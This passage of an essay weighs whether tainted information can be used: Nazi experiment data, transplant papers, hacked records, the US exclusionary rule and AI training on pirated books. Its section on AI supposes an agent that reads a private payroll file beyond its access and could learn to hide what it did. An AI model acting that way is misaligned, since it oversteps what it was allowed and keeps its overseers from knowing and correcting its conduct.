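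Refusing the data is also difficult in practice, because a scientist would have trouble knowing what to refuse. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, argues that tainted information with a practical use tends to get used, and becomes part of medical knowledge without anyone noticing. He now puts more weight on teaching the history and citing carefully than on deciding for or against use. Mydske and Thomassen may have found an example of such unnoticed use. Many papers warn rescuers against actively warming hypothermia patients before they reach hospital, most without citing a source, and the two reviewers suspect that some Dachau conclusions about afterdrop survived in this advice. The link is uncertain, because doctors had warned against rapid warming since Napoleon's retreat from Moscow. The Dachau doctors had also concluded that strong external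 heat never harms a badly chilled person, so if their work did shape the advice, it was through their explanation of afterdrop and not their recommendation.

### What institutions decided

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the danger of phosgene, a poisonous gas that factories use to make plastics and pesticides. A consulting firm included results from a Nazi experiment in its draft. Cohen reports that a doctor named Bickenbach exposed 52 prisoners in occupied France to the gas, and that four died. Twenty-two of the agency's scientists wrote to its head, Lee Thomas, expressing concern, though they disagreed about whether anyone should ever use such data. Within three days Thomas banned the data from the study, and told a reporter that he couldn't think of a situation "where we would want to use it".

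Some of the scientists also doubted the data, because Bickenbach had not recorded the prisoners' weight or sex or how he measured the fluid in their lungs. The consultants answered that weight and sex hardly mattered with a gas this toxic, and that sick prisoners were a cautious model for vulnerable members of the public. Cohen calls the ban a knee-jerk reaction that left people living near the factories at risk. But the agency could still use animal experiments and the medical records of workers exposed by accident, and Cohen concedes that nobody knew whether the Nazi figures would have changed the estimate. The ban may have done very little harm, but Thomas imposed it without finding out.

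The Vienna Protocol of 2017, by contrast, allows surgeons to use the paintings in the Pernkopf atlas to save lives, provided they make known to everyone what the paintings are. Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, wrote it after surgeons and historians asked whether doctors could use the atlas. Jewish law normally forbids deriving benefit from the dead, but it gives priority to saving life. He regarded the disclosure as giving the dead some of the dignity due to them.

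The American Medical Association's code of ethics takes a position between these two. Under the code, as Schweikart and Chaet explain, data from experiments such as the Nazis' should "virtually never be published". It makes an exception when rigorous analysis has validated the data, no similar data exist, and people would certainly die without them. An author who relies on the exception must disclose the source, describe what was unethical about it, give a compelling reason for using the data and honor the victims.

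The first two conditions are hard to meet together, since the usual way to validate a result is to reproduce it from another source. The Dachau data probably fail the first and the phosgene data the second. The atlas easily meets the first, but a strict reader of the rule would have to bar the surgeon from using it, because her patient was in pain but not dying. That seems too strict for a book of accurate drawings, and it suggests that whoever wrote the rule had doubtful experiments in mind.

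The code also names the Tuskegee study, in which American officials watched about 400 Black men with syphilis go untreated from 1932 to 1972. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described 22 other dubious American experiments, and journals never removed their results. Anyone who wants to discard the Dachau data for their origin needs either to discard these results too or to say how bad an experiment must be before its results are discarded.

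The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, contains a simpler rule. Under the current version, adopted in 2024, reports of research that breaks its principles "should not be accepted for publication", with no exception for saving lives. The rule makes most sense as a deterrent, because researchers know before they start that an unethical study will not be published. It is too late to deter Rascher, but he did care about credit and tried to use his secret work to get a university post. Cohen points out that the threat would work on a researcher who wants a career but not on one who is following orders.

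### Transplant papers and hacked data

Transplant research in China has recently tested the rule. China long took organs for transplant from executed prisoners, who could not give free consent, and in 2006 the international Transplantation Society adopted a policy against research that involved them. In a 2019 review in *BMJ Open*, Wendy Rogers and colleagues examined 445 papers reporting on 85,477 transplants in China. In 412 papers (92.5%), the researchers did not say whether the organs had come from executed prisoners, and in 439 (99%) they did not report that the donors had consented. In 19 papers, the researchers stated that no prisoners' organs were involved, but these papers covered 2,688 transplants done before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

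The review could not show how many of the papers used organs from prisoners, because a lack of information about a donor does not prove that the donor was a prisoner. Rogers and colleagues asked journals to retract all of the papers pending an investigation. By April 2020 the website Retraction Watch had counted more than 40 that journals had retracted or flagged, roughly a tenth of the total. The editors acted because the researchers could not show where the organs came from, even though there was no particular reason to think the survival figures wrong. This approach puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to publish.

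That burden is reasonable here, though it would not be for Dachau, because the researchers could have asked about the donors at the time and other surgeons might still be deciding whether to ask. But a retraction, like the withdrawal of the image collection Tiny Images, does not undo work that others have already built on the original.

The same question applies to hacked data, whose victims are mostly alive. In 2015 hackers published the account records of Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana used the records in a 2019 study and found that companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct. The records were genuine and probably irreplaceable, because few executives would have admitted in a survey that they had used the site.

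In 2021, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena proposed conditions for research on hacked data. Researchers should use it only if they cannot get the information another way and the expected benefit to society clearly outweighs the risks. They should also ask for consent where they can, protect people's privacy, state where the data came from and get approval from an ethics board. These conditions are looser than the American Medical Association's test because they don't require anyone's life to depend on the result. Looser conditions are easier to accept for a leak than for a killing, but privacy matters more with a leak, since each new copy or careless table can expose someone again. Asking for consent can also expose people, since a letter asking an Ashley Madison user for permission could reveal the account to whoever opens it.

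## Illegally obtained evidence in court

Journal editors mostly judge tainted research case by case. American criminal courts have a more settled procedure for evidence that the police obtained illegally, developed over more than a century of decisions. Much of this evidence is beyond doubt, since the lack of a warrant doesn't change whether a bag contains heroin. A judge may still keep it from the jury under the exclusionary rule.

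### How an American court decides

A defendant who wants to keep evidence out normally asks the judge before the trial. The judge must decide whether agents of the state violated the defendant's own constitutional rights, whether the violation led to the evidence, and whether an exception applies. If officers illegally search a desk and find the key to a locker full of stolen goods, the defendant can object to the goods as well as the key. Justice Felix Frankfurter called such indirect products "fruit of the poisonous tree" in *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about illegal wiretaps. Some legal writers now apply the phrase to AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

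*Exclusion of Wrongfully Obtained Evidence* (Ho, 2017), which compares rules from around the world, explains that English judges are more willing to admit evidence found through other, improperly obtained evidence. In the leading English case, from 1783, a court refused to hear a woman's improperly obtained confession but admitted the stolen goods it led to.

The oldest American exception is for evidence with an independent source. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal agents raided a company's office without authority and took its papers. A court made them give the papers back, but the government kept copies, and prosecutors used what they had learned to demand the originals. The Supreme Court did not allow this. Justice Holmes added that the facts in the papers were not "sacred and inaccessible", and that the government could still prove them if it learned them from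 an independent source.

*Murray v. United States* (1988) addressed how independent the source has to be. Agents broke into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana and left without touching them. They then got a warrant without telling the magistrate about the break-in, went back and seized 270 bales. The Court ruled that the marijuana was admissible if the agents would have sought the warrant without the break-in and nothing they saw inside had influenced the magistrate. It sent the case back to the lower courts to determine whether the agents would have sought it.

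Attenuation is the weakening of the link between a violation and later evidence to the point where a court no longer treats the evidence as tainted. Frankfurter allowed for this in *Nardone*, and *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) is an example. Narcotics agents broke into the home of a man named Toy without good grounds for arresting him. His statements led them to a dealer who handed over heroin, and the Court excluded both the statements and the heroin from the case against Toy. The agents also arrested Wong Sun illegally, but he was released, returned voluntarily several days later and made a statement. The Court let prosecutors use it because his decision to return had broken the link with the arrest.

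In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Court told judges to consider three factors: how much time passed between the violation and the evidence, whether anything intervened, and how purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was. Detectives had arrested Brown at gunpoint without a warrant or good grounds, and he made his first statement less than two hours later. The Court rejected the state's argument that telling him of his right to silence was enough to break the link between the arrest and his statements.

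The same factors favoured the prosecution in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016). An officer was watching a house after an anonymous tip about drugs. According to a case summary from the UNC School of Government (2016), he stopped a man who had just left it, without reasonable suspicion, and learned that there was a valid warrant for the man's arrest. The officer then arrested and searched the man and found drugs. Only minutes had passed between the stop and the search, which favoured exclusion, but the majority held that the warrant was an intervening circumstance and that the officer had merely been negligent. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that because outstanding warrants are common, the decision gives officers a reason to stop people illegally and check their names.

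The good-faith exception covers officers who reasonably believe that they are acting lawfully. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), California police searched several homes under a warrant signed by a judge. Other judges later found that the evidence had not justified the warrant, but the Court still admitted the drugs the police found. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an officer in Alabama arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer still listed a warrant that had been withdrawn five months earlier. The Court admitted the drugs and pistol found on him, and held that exclusion is meant for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or sometimes for repeated careless errors.

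### *Nix v. Williams*

The remaining exception, inevitable discovery, covers evidence that the police would have found lawfully if they had waited. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). FindLaw publishes the opinions, which set out the facts in detail.

On 24 December 1968, ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared from a YMCA in Des Moines, Iowa. Witnesses saw Robert Williams, who had recently escaped from a mental hospital, carry a large bundle out of the building. The police found his car the next day in Davenport, 160 miles to the east, and some of the girl's clothes at a rest stop on the way.

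Williams surrendered in Davenport on his lawyer's advice. The police promised not to question him on the drive back to Des Moines but refused to let a lawyer ride with him. Detective Leaming, who knew that Williams was deeply religious, said during the drive that they should stop and find the body, because the parents deserved a Christian burial for a girl taken from them on Christmas Eve. Williams had said several times that he would tell the whole story after seeing his lawyer in Des Moines, but he led the police to the body. A jury convicted him of murder. In *Brewer v. Williams* (1977), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Leaming's speech amounted to interrogation and that Williams had not given up his right to a lawyer, so the conviction could not stand.

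Iowa tried Williams again. MSU Libraries' *Exclusionary Rule*, an open textbook, notes that prosecutors left out what he had said in the car but still offered the body as evidence. The body was plainly fruit of the violation, since the police had found it by following his directions.

But about 200 volunteers had been searching since around 10 a.m. on the day of the drive, moving west towards Des Moines with instructions to check roads, ditches and culverts. The officers in charge called off the search at 3 p.m., when Williams began to cooperate. One team was then two and a half miles from the body, which lay in a ditch beside a culvert. Ruxlow, who organized the search, testified that he would have continued it into the next county and already had a map of the area. By one estimate, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find the body. The weather was freezing, so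 the body would have been in much the same condition when they reached it.

The Court admitted the body. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that exclusion should leave the prosecution where it would have been if the police had obeyed the law. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the police would more likely than not have found the evidence lawfully.

Williams argued that prosecutors should also have to show that the police had acted in good faith. The lower court had agreed, reasoning that officers might otherwise be tempted to break the rules on purpose. Burger replied that an officer can rarely calculate whether someone would have found the evidence anyway. This is less convincing when the officer knows that 200 people are already looking for it. Justice Stevens had a better answer, which is that an officer who breaks the rules still risks losing the evidence, because prosecutors may fail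 to prove that it would have been found anyway. Stevens added that Leaming could have waited an hour or so until he and Williams reached Des Moines, and that his shortcut had led to 15 years of litigation.

Justice Brennan accepted the exception but wanted stronger proof. With an independent source, the police have obtained the evidence lawfully, whereas inevitable discovery depends on a finding about something that never happened. Brennan's caution seems right in general, because people describing what they would have done usually have a stake in the answer. Ruxlow, for example, had not yet divided up the map of the next county, and Williams called Ruxlow's account an after-the-fact rationalization. But the distance to the body and the instruction to check culverts supported it.

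### What the justifications explain

Ho groups the arguments for exclusion by whether they criticize the conduct of the police who obtained the evidence, the prosecutors who offer it, or the court that relies on it. Four of the justifications correspond roughly to the general reasons for caring about provenance. Reliability corresponds to the reason based on evidence, and deterrence is a reason in both settings. Judicial integrity resembles complicity, and the protection of rights resembles the claims of the people who were wronged.

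Reliability explains why courts exclude forced confessions, since people in pain or fear say what their questioners want to hear. It can even justify excluding a confession that turns out to be true. Ho compares forcing a confession to speeding, which is dangerous even when the trip ends without an accident. In Singapore, a wrongly obtained statement becomes admissible once later discoveries confirm it, which makes sense if reliability is all that matters. English courts still exclude the statement, so they must have another reason. Reliability also gives no reason to exclude drugs or a body, and it explains none of the American exceptions. Whether the agents would have sought a warrant anyway had no effect on how reliable the marijuana in the Boston warehouse was as evidence.

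Deterrence, which the Supreme Court now treats as the main purpose of the rule, explains the exceptions better. It most easily explains the good-faith exception, because an officer who reasonably trusts a judge's warrant has done nothing the Court wants to discourage. It also explains why flagrant misconduct counts against the prosecution under *Brown*. If the police had an independent source, the violation gained them nothing, so admitting the evidence does not reward it. Deterrence fits inevitable discovery less well, because Leaming deliberately broke a promise and the state could still use the body as evidence, though not Williams's statements.

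Protecting the defendant's rights means putting him back, as far as possible, in the position he would have been in without the violation. Independent source and inevitable discovery both follow from this aim, since Williams would have faced the body as evidence anyway. This aim also explains why only the person whose rights the police violated can object. In *Wong Sun*, the Court excluded the heroin from the case against Toy but allowed it against Wong Sun, because the agents had not violated Wong Sun's rights in getting it. But the good-faith exception makes little sense on this view, because the man in *Herring* was arrested on an invalid warrant whether or not the officer knew about the mistake.

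Judicial integrity is the idea that a court should not lend its authority to lawbreaking by the state. One objection is that the police, not the court, broke the law. Ho replies that the police, prosecutors and courts can count as parts of one collective agent, the state, which contradicts itself when it breaks the law to enforce it. He has also defended the related view that a trial is partly a check on whether the government is acting lawfully when it asks for a conviction. Judicial integrity easily explains why courts admit evidence from an independent source, since the police obtained that evidence lawfully. It has more trouble explaining *Nix*, where the court relied on evidence that an unlawful interrogation had actually produced. Stevens thought the trial was untainted because the searchers would have found the body anyway, but this reasoning emphasizes the fairness of the trial more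 than the court's association with Leaming.

No single justification accounts for all the exceptions, and Ho notes that legal systems usually rely on several at once.

### Exclusionary reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz described a more general idea, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some other reason. In one of his examples, a woman named Ann has to decide about an investment late in the evening, after a long day. She thinks she is too tired to trust her judgment, so she refuses to act on the arguments for or against investing. Her tiredness is not an argument against the investment, and a better offer would not outweigh it.

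The exclusionary rule has a similar effect on a judge who decides a case without a jury. The judge may be certain that the drugs were in the defendant's flat, which is a good reason to convict, but the rule is a reason not to convict on that basis. The judge does not have to doubt the evidence or forget it. The strength of the evidence does not matter either, so when the rule applies, 270 bales of marijuana are as inadmissible as a single cigarette. Jurors, however, normally never learn of the excluded evidence, so they have nothing to disregard.

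The rule also bars only certain uses of the evidence. American prosecutors may sometimes use illegally obtained evidence to contradict a defendant who lies on the witness stand, even though they cannot use it to prove guilt. Raz's account allows for this, because an exclusionary reason can rule out some reasons, or some uses of them, but not others.

In Australia, by contrast, judges weigh the reasons for admitting improperly obtained evidence against the reasons for excluding it, and may consider how important the evidence is. Its origin is therefore an ordinary consideration that others can outweigh. Ho reports a worry that, under this kind of balancing, sufficiently damning evidence will seem to excuse whatever the police did to get it. The American Supreme Court also weighs advantages and disadvantages, but mainly when it creates exceptions to its rule excluding such evidence. Where no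 exception applies, the rule is close to what Raz meant by an exclusionary reason, though judges set the exceptions by the ordinary weighing that such a reason is supposed to prevent.

### Evidence from torture

Courts are strictest about torture. *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005) concerned foreign nationals whom the British government had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. They appealed to a special commission, which had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Court of Appeal had said that the commission could consider statements that foreign officials might have obtained by torture without British involvement, as long as it allowed for their possible unreliability. All seven judges in the House of Lords disagreed.

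Lord Hoffmann concluded that the ban on evidence obtained by torture was meant to protect the integrity of the courts, so the torturer's nationality made no difference. If the ban were meant to discipline officials, he reasoned, it would achieve nothing in this case, because foreign torturers would not care what an English court did with the statements. Lord Hope added that if unreliability were the only problem, judges could simply give the statements less weight.

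The judges nevertheless accepted that ministers and the police could act on the same information. Lord Nicholls thought it would be ludicrous for the police to ignore the location of a ticking bomb because someone had learned it through torture. He admitted that using the information condones torture "in a sense", but he thought governments need not endanger their citizens to avoid this. Most police decisions, such as a search or an arrest, are urgent and temporary, while a court settles a person's guilt or liberty after deliberation. If someone later challenged an arrest, Nicholls would let the police explain it by telling the court what they had known.

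This division fits the integrity argument better than the deterrence argument. A foreign agency that tortures people to get intelligence probably cares more about whether other governments act on it than about whether an English court will hear it. Lord Brown insisted that Britain must do nothing to promote torture, but also thought it need not break off relations with states whose interrogation methods caused concern. Continuing to accept their information could encourage them, even if nobody in Britain asks for it.

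The judges disagreed about what to do when nobody knows how officials got a statement. Three of them, led by Lord Bingham, would have excluded it if there was a real risk that it came from torture. The other four would have excluded it only if the commission found that it probably came from torture. Bingham said that nobody could meet this test in practice, because "the foreign torturer does not boast of his trade", and the detainee might not even know what the statement said. Lord Brown replied that Bingham's test could exclude statements that were probably voluntary. But Lord Hoffmann noted that the security services tended not to ask how their foreign contacts got information. The majority's test gives them little reason to start asking, because they can keep using a statement as long as nobody knows how it was obtained.

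The European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) concerned threats by the police. Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped and killed a boy in Frankfurt in 2002 and demanded a ransom. The police arrested him after he collected the money. Because they hoped the boy was still alive, an officer threatened Gäfgen with severe pain, and he told them where the body was. The German trial court excluded this confession but admitted the body and other physical evidence it had led to. Gäfgen then confessed again at his trial, and the court convicted him of murder.

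The European Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which human rights law forbids even to save a life. By a majority, it also held that the trial had been fair. *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)*, by REDRESS, a charity that took part in the case, explains that the majority found no direct link between the threat and the conviction, because the second confession and other untainted evidence were enough to prove guilt. Some judges thought courts should always exclude evidence from torture, even if it makes no difference to the verdict.

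The majority's reasoning resembles that in *Wong Sun*, where a voluntary act broke the link with the original violation. But Wong Sun was free when he returned to make his statement. Gäfgen confessed again after the court had refused to exclude the body, and he may have felt he had little left to gain by staying silent.

### Whether the guilty go free

The best-known objection to the exclusionary rule comes from Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, who complained in 1926 that "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered". Williams and Gäfgen did not go free, and studies from around the time of *Leon* suggest that few defendants do. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office examined the cases of 2,804 federal defendants and found that judges had excluded evidence from illegal searches in 1.3% of them. The legal scholar Thomas Davies estimated in 1983 that prosecutors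 lost between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests because of illegal searches, counting losses at every stage from the charging decision to the verdict. For drug arrests, where the case often depends on what the police found, the range was 2.8% to 7.1%.

The majority in *Leon* replied that a small percentage of a large number of arrests is still many people. But these figures include cases that would not exist if the police had obeyed the law, since they might never have found the drugs without the illegal search. Potter Stewart, a retired Supreme Court justice, argued in 1983 that critics who blame the rule for such losses are really objecting to the constitutional limits on searches.

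It is harder to know whether exclusion deters the police. For it to do so, Ho writes, officers would need to know the rules, learn when a judge excludes their evidence, care about convictions as well as arrests, and expect their misconduct to be discovered. Many searches also have nothing to do with a trial, such as those meant only to get weapons off the street. In a well-known 1970 study, Dallin Oaks concluded that no test then available could reliably measure the rule's overall effect. Ho still considers the evidence inconclusive.

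Excluding evidence does seem to change how some officers behave. For a study published in 1987, Myron Orfield interviewed 26 narcotics officers in Chicago, who described becoming more careful after losing evidence in court. Nearly all of them also said that officers sometimes lied at the hearings where judges decide whether to exclude evidence. The sample was small, but it suggests that a rule against illegally obtained evidence can encourage people to hide violations as well as to avoid them.

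### What could carry over to AI

Parts of this procedure would apply easily to the manager whose AI agent took the nurses' average salary from a private payroll file. If another agent that had never seen the file found the hospital's public table, the manager would have an independent source. The manager could also argue that an ordinary search would have found the table anyway. As in *Nix*, the person who wants to keep the result should have to prove this, ideally with a log showing that such a search was already running. Unlike the Iowa police, the manager can also run the lawful search afterwards and see what it finds. *Murray* suggests that nothing from the payroll file should guide that second search.

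The distinction between acting on information and judging someone by it could also apply to AI systems. A company might let an AI system fix a security hole it read about in stolen emails, but forbid it to use the same emails when deciding whether to dismiss an employee.

Deterrence works differently for an AI agent, because a developer can penalize it in training for opening the file instead of relying on it to hear about a lost case. The developer can do this and still keep the salary figure, so discarding the figure would mainly deter the people in charge, who could otherwise become careless about correcting an agent whose shortcuts make them money. The agent might also learn to hide what it did, like the officers who lied in court.

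The argument that exclusion protects rights is harder to apply to AI systems. Exclusion helps the person whom the police wronged, because that person is on trial. Deleting a salary figure does much less for the hospital. The American rule also applies only to the state, and since 1921 the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to use papers that private people stole without the government's involvement. Most AI developers are private companies, so they would need some other reason to adopt a similar rule.

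Exclusion works best when the person deciding the case never sees the evidence. A judge can keep a document from a jury, but in a trial without a jury, the judge may read the document, exclude it and then decide whether the defendant is guilty. In experiments published in 2005, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases containing inadmissible information. Several kinds of this information influenced the judges' decisions, including privileged conversations between lawyers and clients. But the judges were able to disregard a confession that the police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer.

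An AI system told to ignore a document it has just read is in the same position as a judge who must disregard evidence after seeing it. Its overseers can restart the task with a fresh copy that has never seen the document, as a court can retry a case with a new jury. This doesn't work if the document was in the system's training data, because every copy of the model has learned from it.

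## Language models trained on pirated books

Several companies have trained language models on books from shadow libraries, which are websites that offer free downloads of books and articles regardless of copyright. Piracy does not change a book's text, just as an illegal search does not change the drugs that police find, so a model learns the same things from a pirated book as from a copy bought in a shop. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California disagreed about whether the source should matter anyway, in rulings issued two days apart.

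American copyright law generally forbids copying a book without permission, but it allows copying that counts as fair use. Courts consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor favours transformative uses, which serve a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Google, for example, scanned whole books to build a search tool that showed only scattered snippets, and an appeals court found this fair. The fourth factor usually matters most, because copyright exists to give people a reason to keep writing. The copier must prove that the use was fair, and may have to pay for a licence if they can't. None of the four factors is about how the copier got the work, though judges may consider other things.

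### Two rulings in one week

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first ruling, *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in a suit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors had brought against Anthropic. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, including some it already had in pirated form, and scanned them after tearing off their bindings. It kept all the downloaded and scanned books in a central library and copied some of them to train language models.

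Alsup judged each of these activities separately. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly" transformative. The Copyright Alliance, an association of copyright owners, attacked that conclusion in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because, as the law firm Finnegan explains, each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had destroyed, and there was no evidence that the company had shared the scans. Downloading pirated books to build the library was not fair use. Alsup wrote that someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop".

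Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book they could have bought. He called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier used the file only for training and then threw it away. But he did not decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. The law firm Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) calls the passage dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts.

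Lawyers disagree about whether Alsup allowed training on pirated copies. Goodwin thinks he left the question open. Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* objects that he allowed training on books "however obtained". His later summary, in the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), supports the Guild's reading. He wrote that Anthropic's copying of the three authors' books during training was fair use, and that their books were among those it had pirated. On this reading, a developer infringes copyright by downloading a pirated book, but not by copying that file again for training.

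Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) two days later. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the rights to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. Meanwhile, Meta had downloaded LibGen, a large shadow library, to find out whether its books were useful for training. In spring 2023, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on them. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen had most of the books certain publishers could offer.

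Chhabria ruled for Meta. He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, and so found them transformative too. He accepted that using a shadow library might be evidence of bad faith. Courts are unsure whether bad faith matters to fair use, but he wrote that even if it does, it "doesn't move the needle" given the rest of the evidence. He also doubted that it should matter much, because bad faith concerns the user's morals, and the question in copyright law is whether the use benefits the public. This reasoning is close to the content-only view, although Chhabria applied it to a use rather than a result.

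Chhabria put much more weight on market harm. A model can produce endless biographies or romance novels that compete with the ones it learned from, even if it never copies a sentence. He called this market dilution and thought it would often make training illegal. Alsup had dismissed this worry by comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria replied that teaching children does not let one person generate countless competing books with very little effort. But the authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it, while Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 did not noticeably affect their sales. Chhabria wrote that the ruling meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments".

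Each judge's reasoning is more lenient than the other's in some cases. Suppose one developer buys thousands of romance novels and trains a model that fills online shops with new ones. Another pirates celebrity memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them, and trains a model that takes no sales from them. Alsup's reasoning would clear the first developer and probably make the second liable for the downloads, while Chhabria's could easily do the reverse.

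### Whether a lawful use cures an unlawful acquisition

Chhabria thought that calling the downloads piracy "begs the question", because the point of a fair use analysis is to decide whether copying without permission was unlawful. He imagined a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. This would almost certainly be fair use, so not every copy from a pirate site infringes copyright.

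Alsup thought the earlier cases depended partly on where the first copy came from. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains how he distinguished the cases of two game companies that had copied software to make compatible products. Those companies had bought the cartridges they copied, whereas Anthropic's first copies were not made from authorized copies. Chhabria denied that fair use has to start from an authorized copy. An appeals court had suggested in 1992 that it does, but he thought that court had misread the cases it relied on.

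Chhabria's example is weaker than it looks because his researcher has to visit shadow libraries to write an article about them, whereas Meta, he conceded, could more easily have got its books elsewhere. Training requires the text of a novel, but that doesn't explain why a developer needs to get the text for free. Anthropic showed that a developer can buy books and scan them. In the terms of evidence law, this gave it an independent source for the books it had both pirated and bought, but not for those it had only pirated.

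Buying the books would have done little for the authors. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books. At $15 each, these would have cost about $10,000, and much of that would have gone to shops and publishers. Buying a novel also doesn't give anyone permission to train on it. Chhabria reasoned that a few lost sales to AI developers could not outweigh a use this transformative. An author who mainly objects that a model competes with her books, or that nobody paid her for their use in training, would have much the same complaint if the developer had bought a copy.

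The two results are also partly compatible because the facts differed. Anthropic kept its pirated books as a general library, including ones it no longer planned to train on, while Chhabria found that training was the ultimate purpose of every Meta download the plaintiffs identified. A judge could hold that a good purpose excuses only the copies that serve it, and so rule against Anthropic and for Meta. But the two judges would still disagree about a developer who pirates a book, trains on it once and deletes it.

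### Whether ignoring the source rewards piracy

The authors told Chhabria that a ruling for Meta would encourage other AI companies to use pirated books and support shadow libraries. He answered that they had no evidence of such support and were again assuming what they had to prove, because the case was about whether developers should have to pay for the books they train on.

His second answer deals only with payment for training. If training is fair use, a developer still needs a copy of each book, and can either buy it or download it for free. A court that disregards the source removes a reason to buy and puts developers who pay at a disadvantage. Meta stopped negotiating with publishers once it knew what LibGen contained, which suggests that companies respond to this incentive, although the difficulty of finding out who held the rights also played a part.

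Chhabria accepted that the source could matter. It could have counted against Meta if its visits had earned the shadow libraries advertising revenue, or if its downloads had helped other people get pirated books. The authors' lawyer suggested that large companies make shadow libraries more respectable by using them, but admitted that the record contained no evidence of this. One of Meta's experts thought the company had probably contributed computing power to the file-sharing network it used. But according to a 2010 article that the authors cited, books made up less than 1% of the files on such networks.

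Copyright owners can also sue the libraries, but this seems to have done little so far to stop developers from using them. A federal court found LibGen liable for willful infringement in 2017, and Meta downloaded it five years later. In November 2022 prosecutors indicted the founders of another library, Z-Library, and Meta later downloaded Anna's Archive, which includes Z-Library's books. Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib* reports a more recent victory over a shadow library, but the defendant in a default judgment never fought the case and may never pay.

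In a brief supporting the copyright owners suing OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026) instead argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Developers could then be liable for the training as well as the download. A penalty for the download alone would make piracy unprofitable if it exceeded the money saved and developers expected to be caught. But it may take a stronger threat to deter developers who hide their sources.

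### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. The law allowed damages for each book from as little as $200, if the company had reasonably believed that its copying was fair, up to $150,000, if it had infringed willfully. With about 482,000 eligible books, the total could have been from $96 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before costs and fees. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) notes that copyright owners had submitted claims for 91.3% of the books by April.

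Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, another shadow library, along with any copies, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It does not have to destroy any models. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports the company's statement that it did not use any part of either collection to train any language model it has released commercially. If that is true, deleting its commercial models would not have removed anything learned from those files. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released, or pirated books from other sources.

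Copyright owners gave up only claims about Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed books. They can still sue over what its models produce and over its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of unlisted books keep all their claims. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* reports that some copyright owners outside the settlement, including the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul*, are already suing. Anthropic says that a three-year time limit bars the claims of one group that opted out, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

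The known appeal is about lawyers' fees, not piracy or training. The judge awarded about $101.6 million of the $187.5 million that the authors' lawyers had requested. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two firms left out of the award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Because Anthropic settled, an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's fair use ruling in this case.

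### Meta and NVIDIA

The authors' case against Meta continues, but it is now mainly about uploading. Meta downloaded the libraries with BitTorrent, a system in which each user downloads pieces of a file from other users and normally uploads pieces to them. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the company from sharing files it had finished downloading, but the script apparently didn't stop it from sharing files it was still downloading. In March 2026 the court let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement by sharing files in this way.

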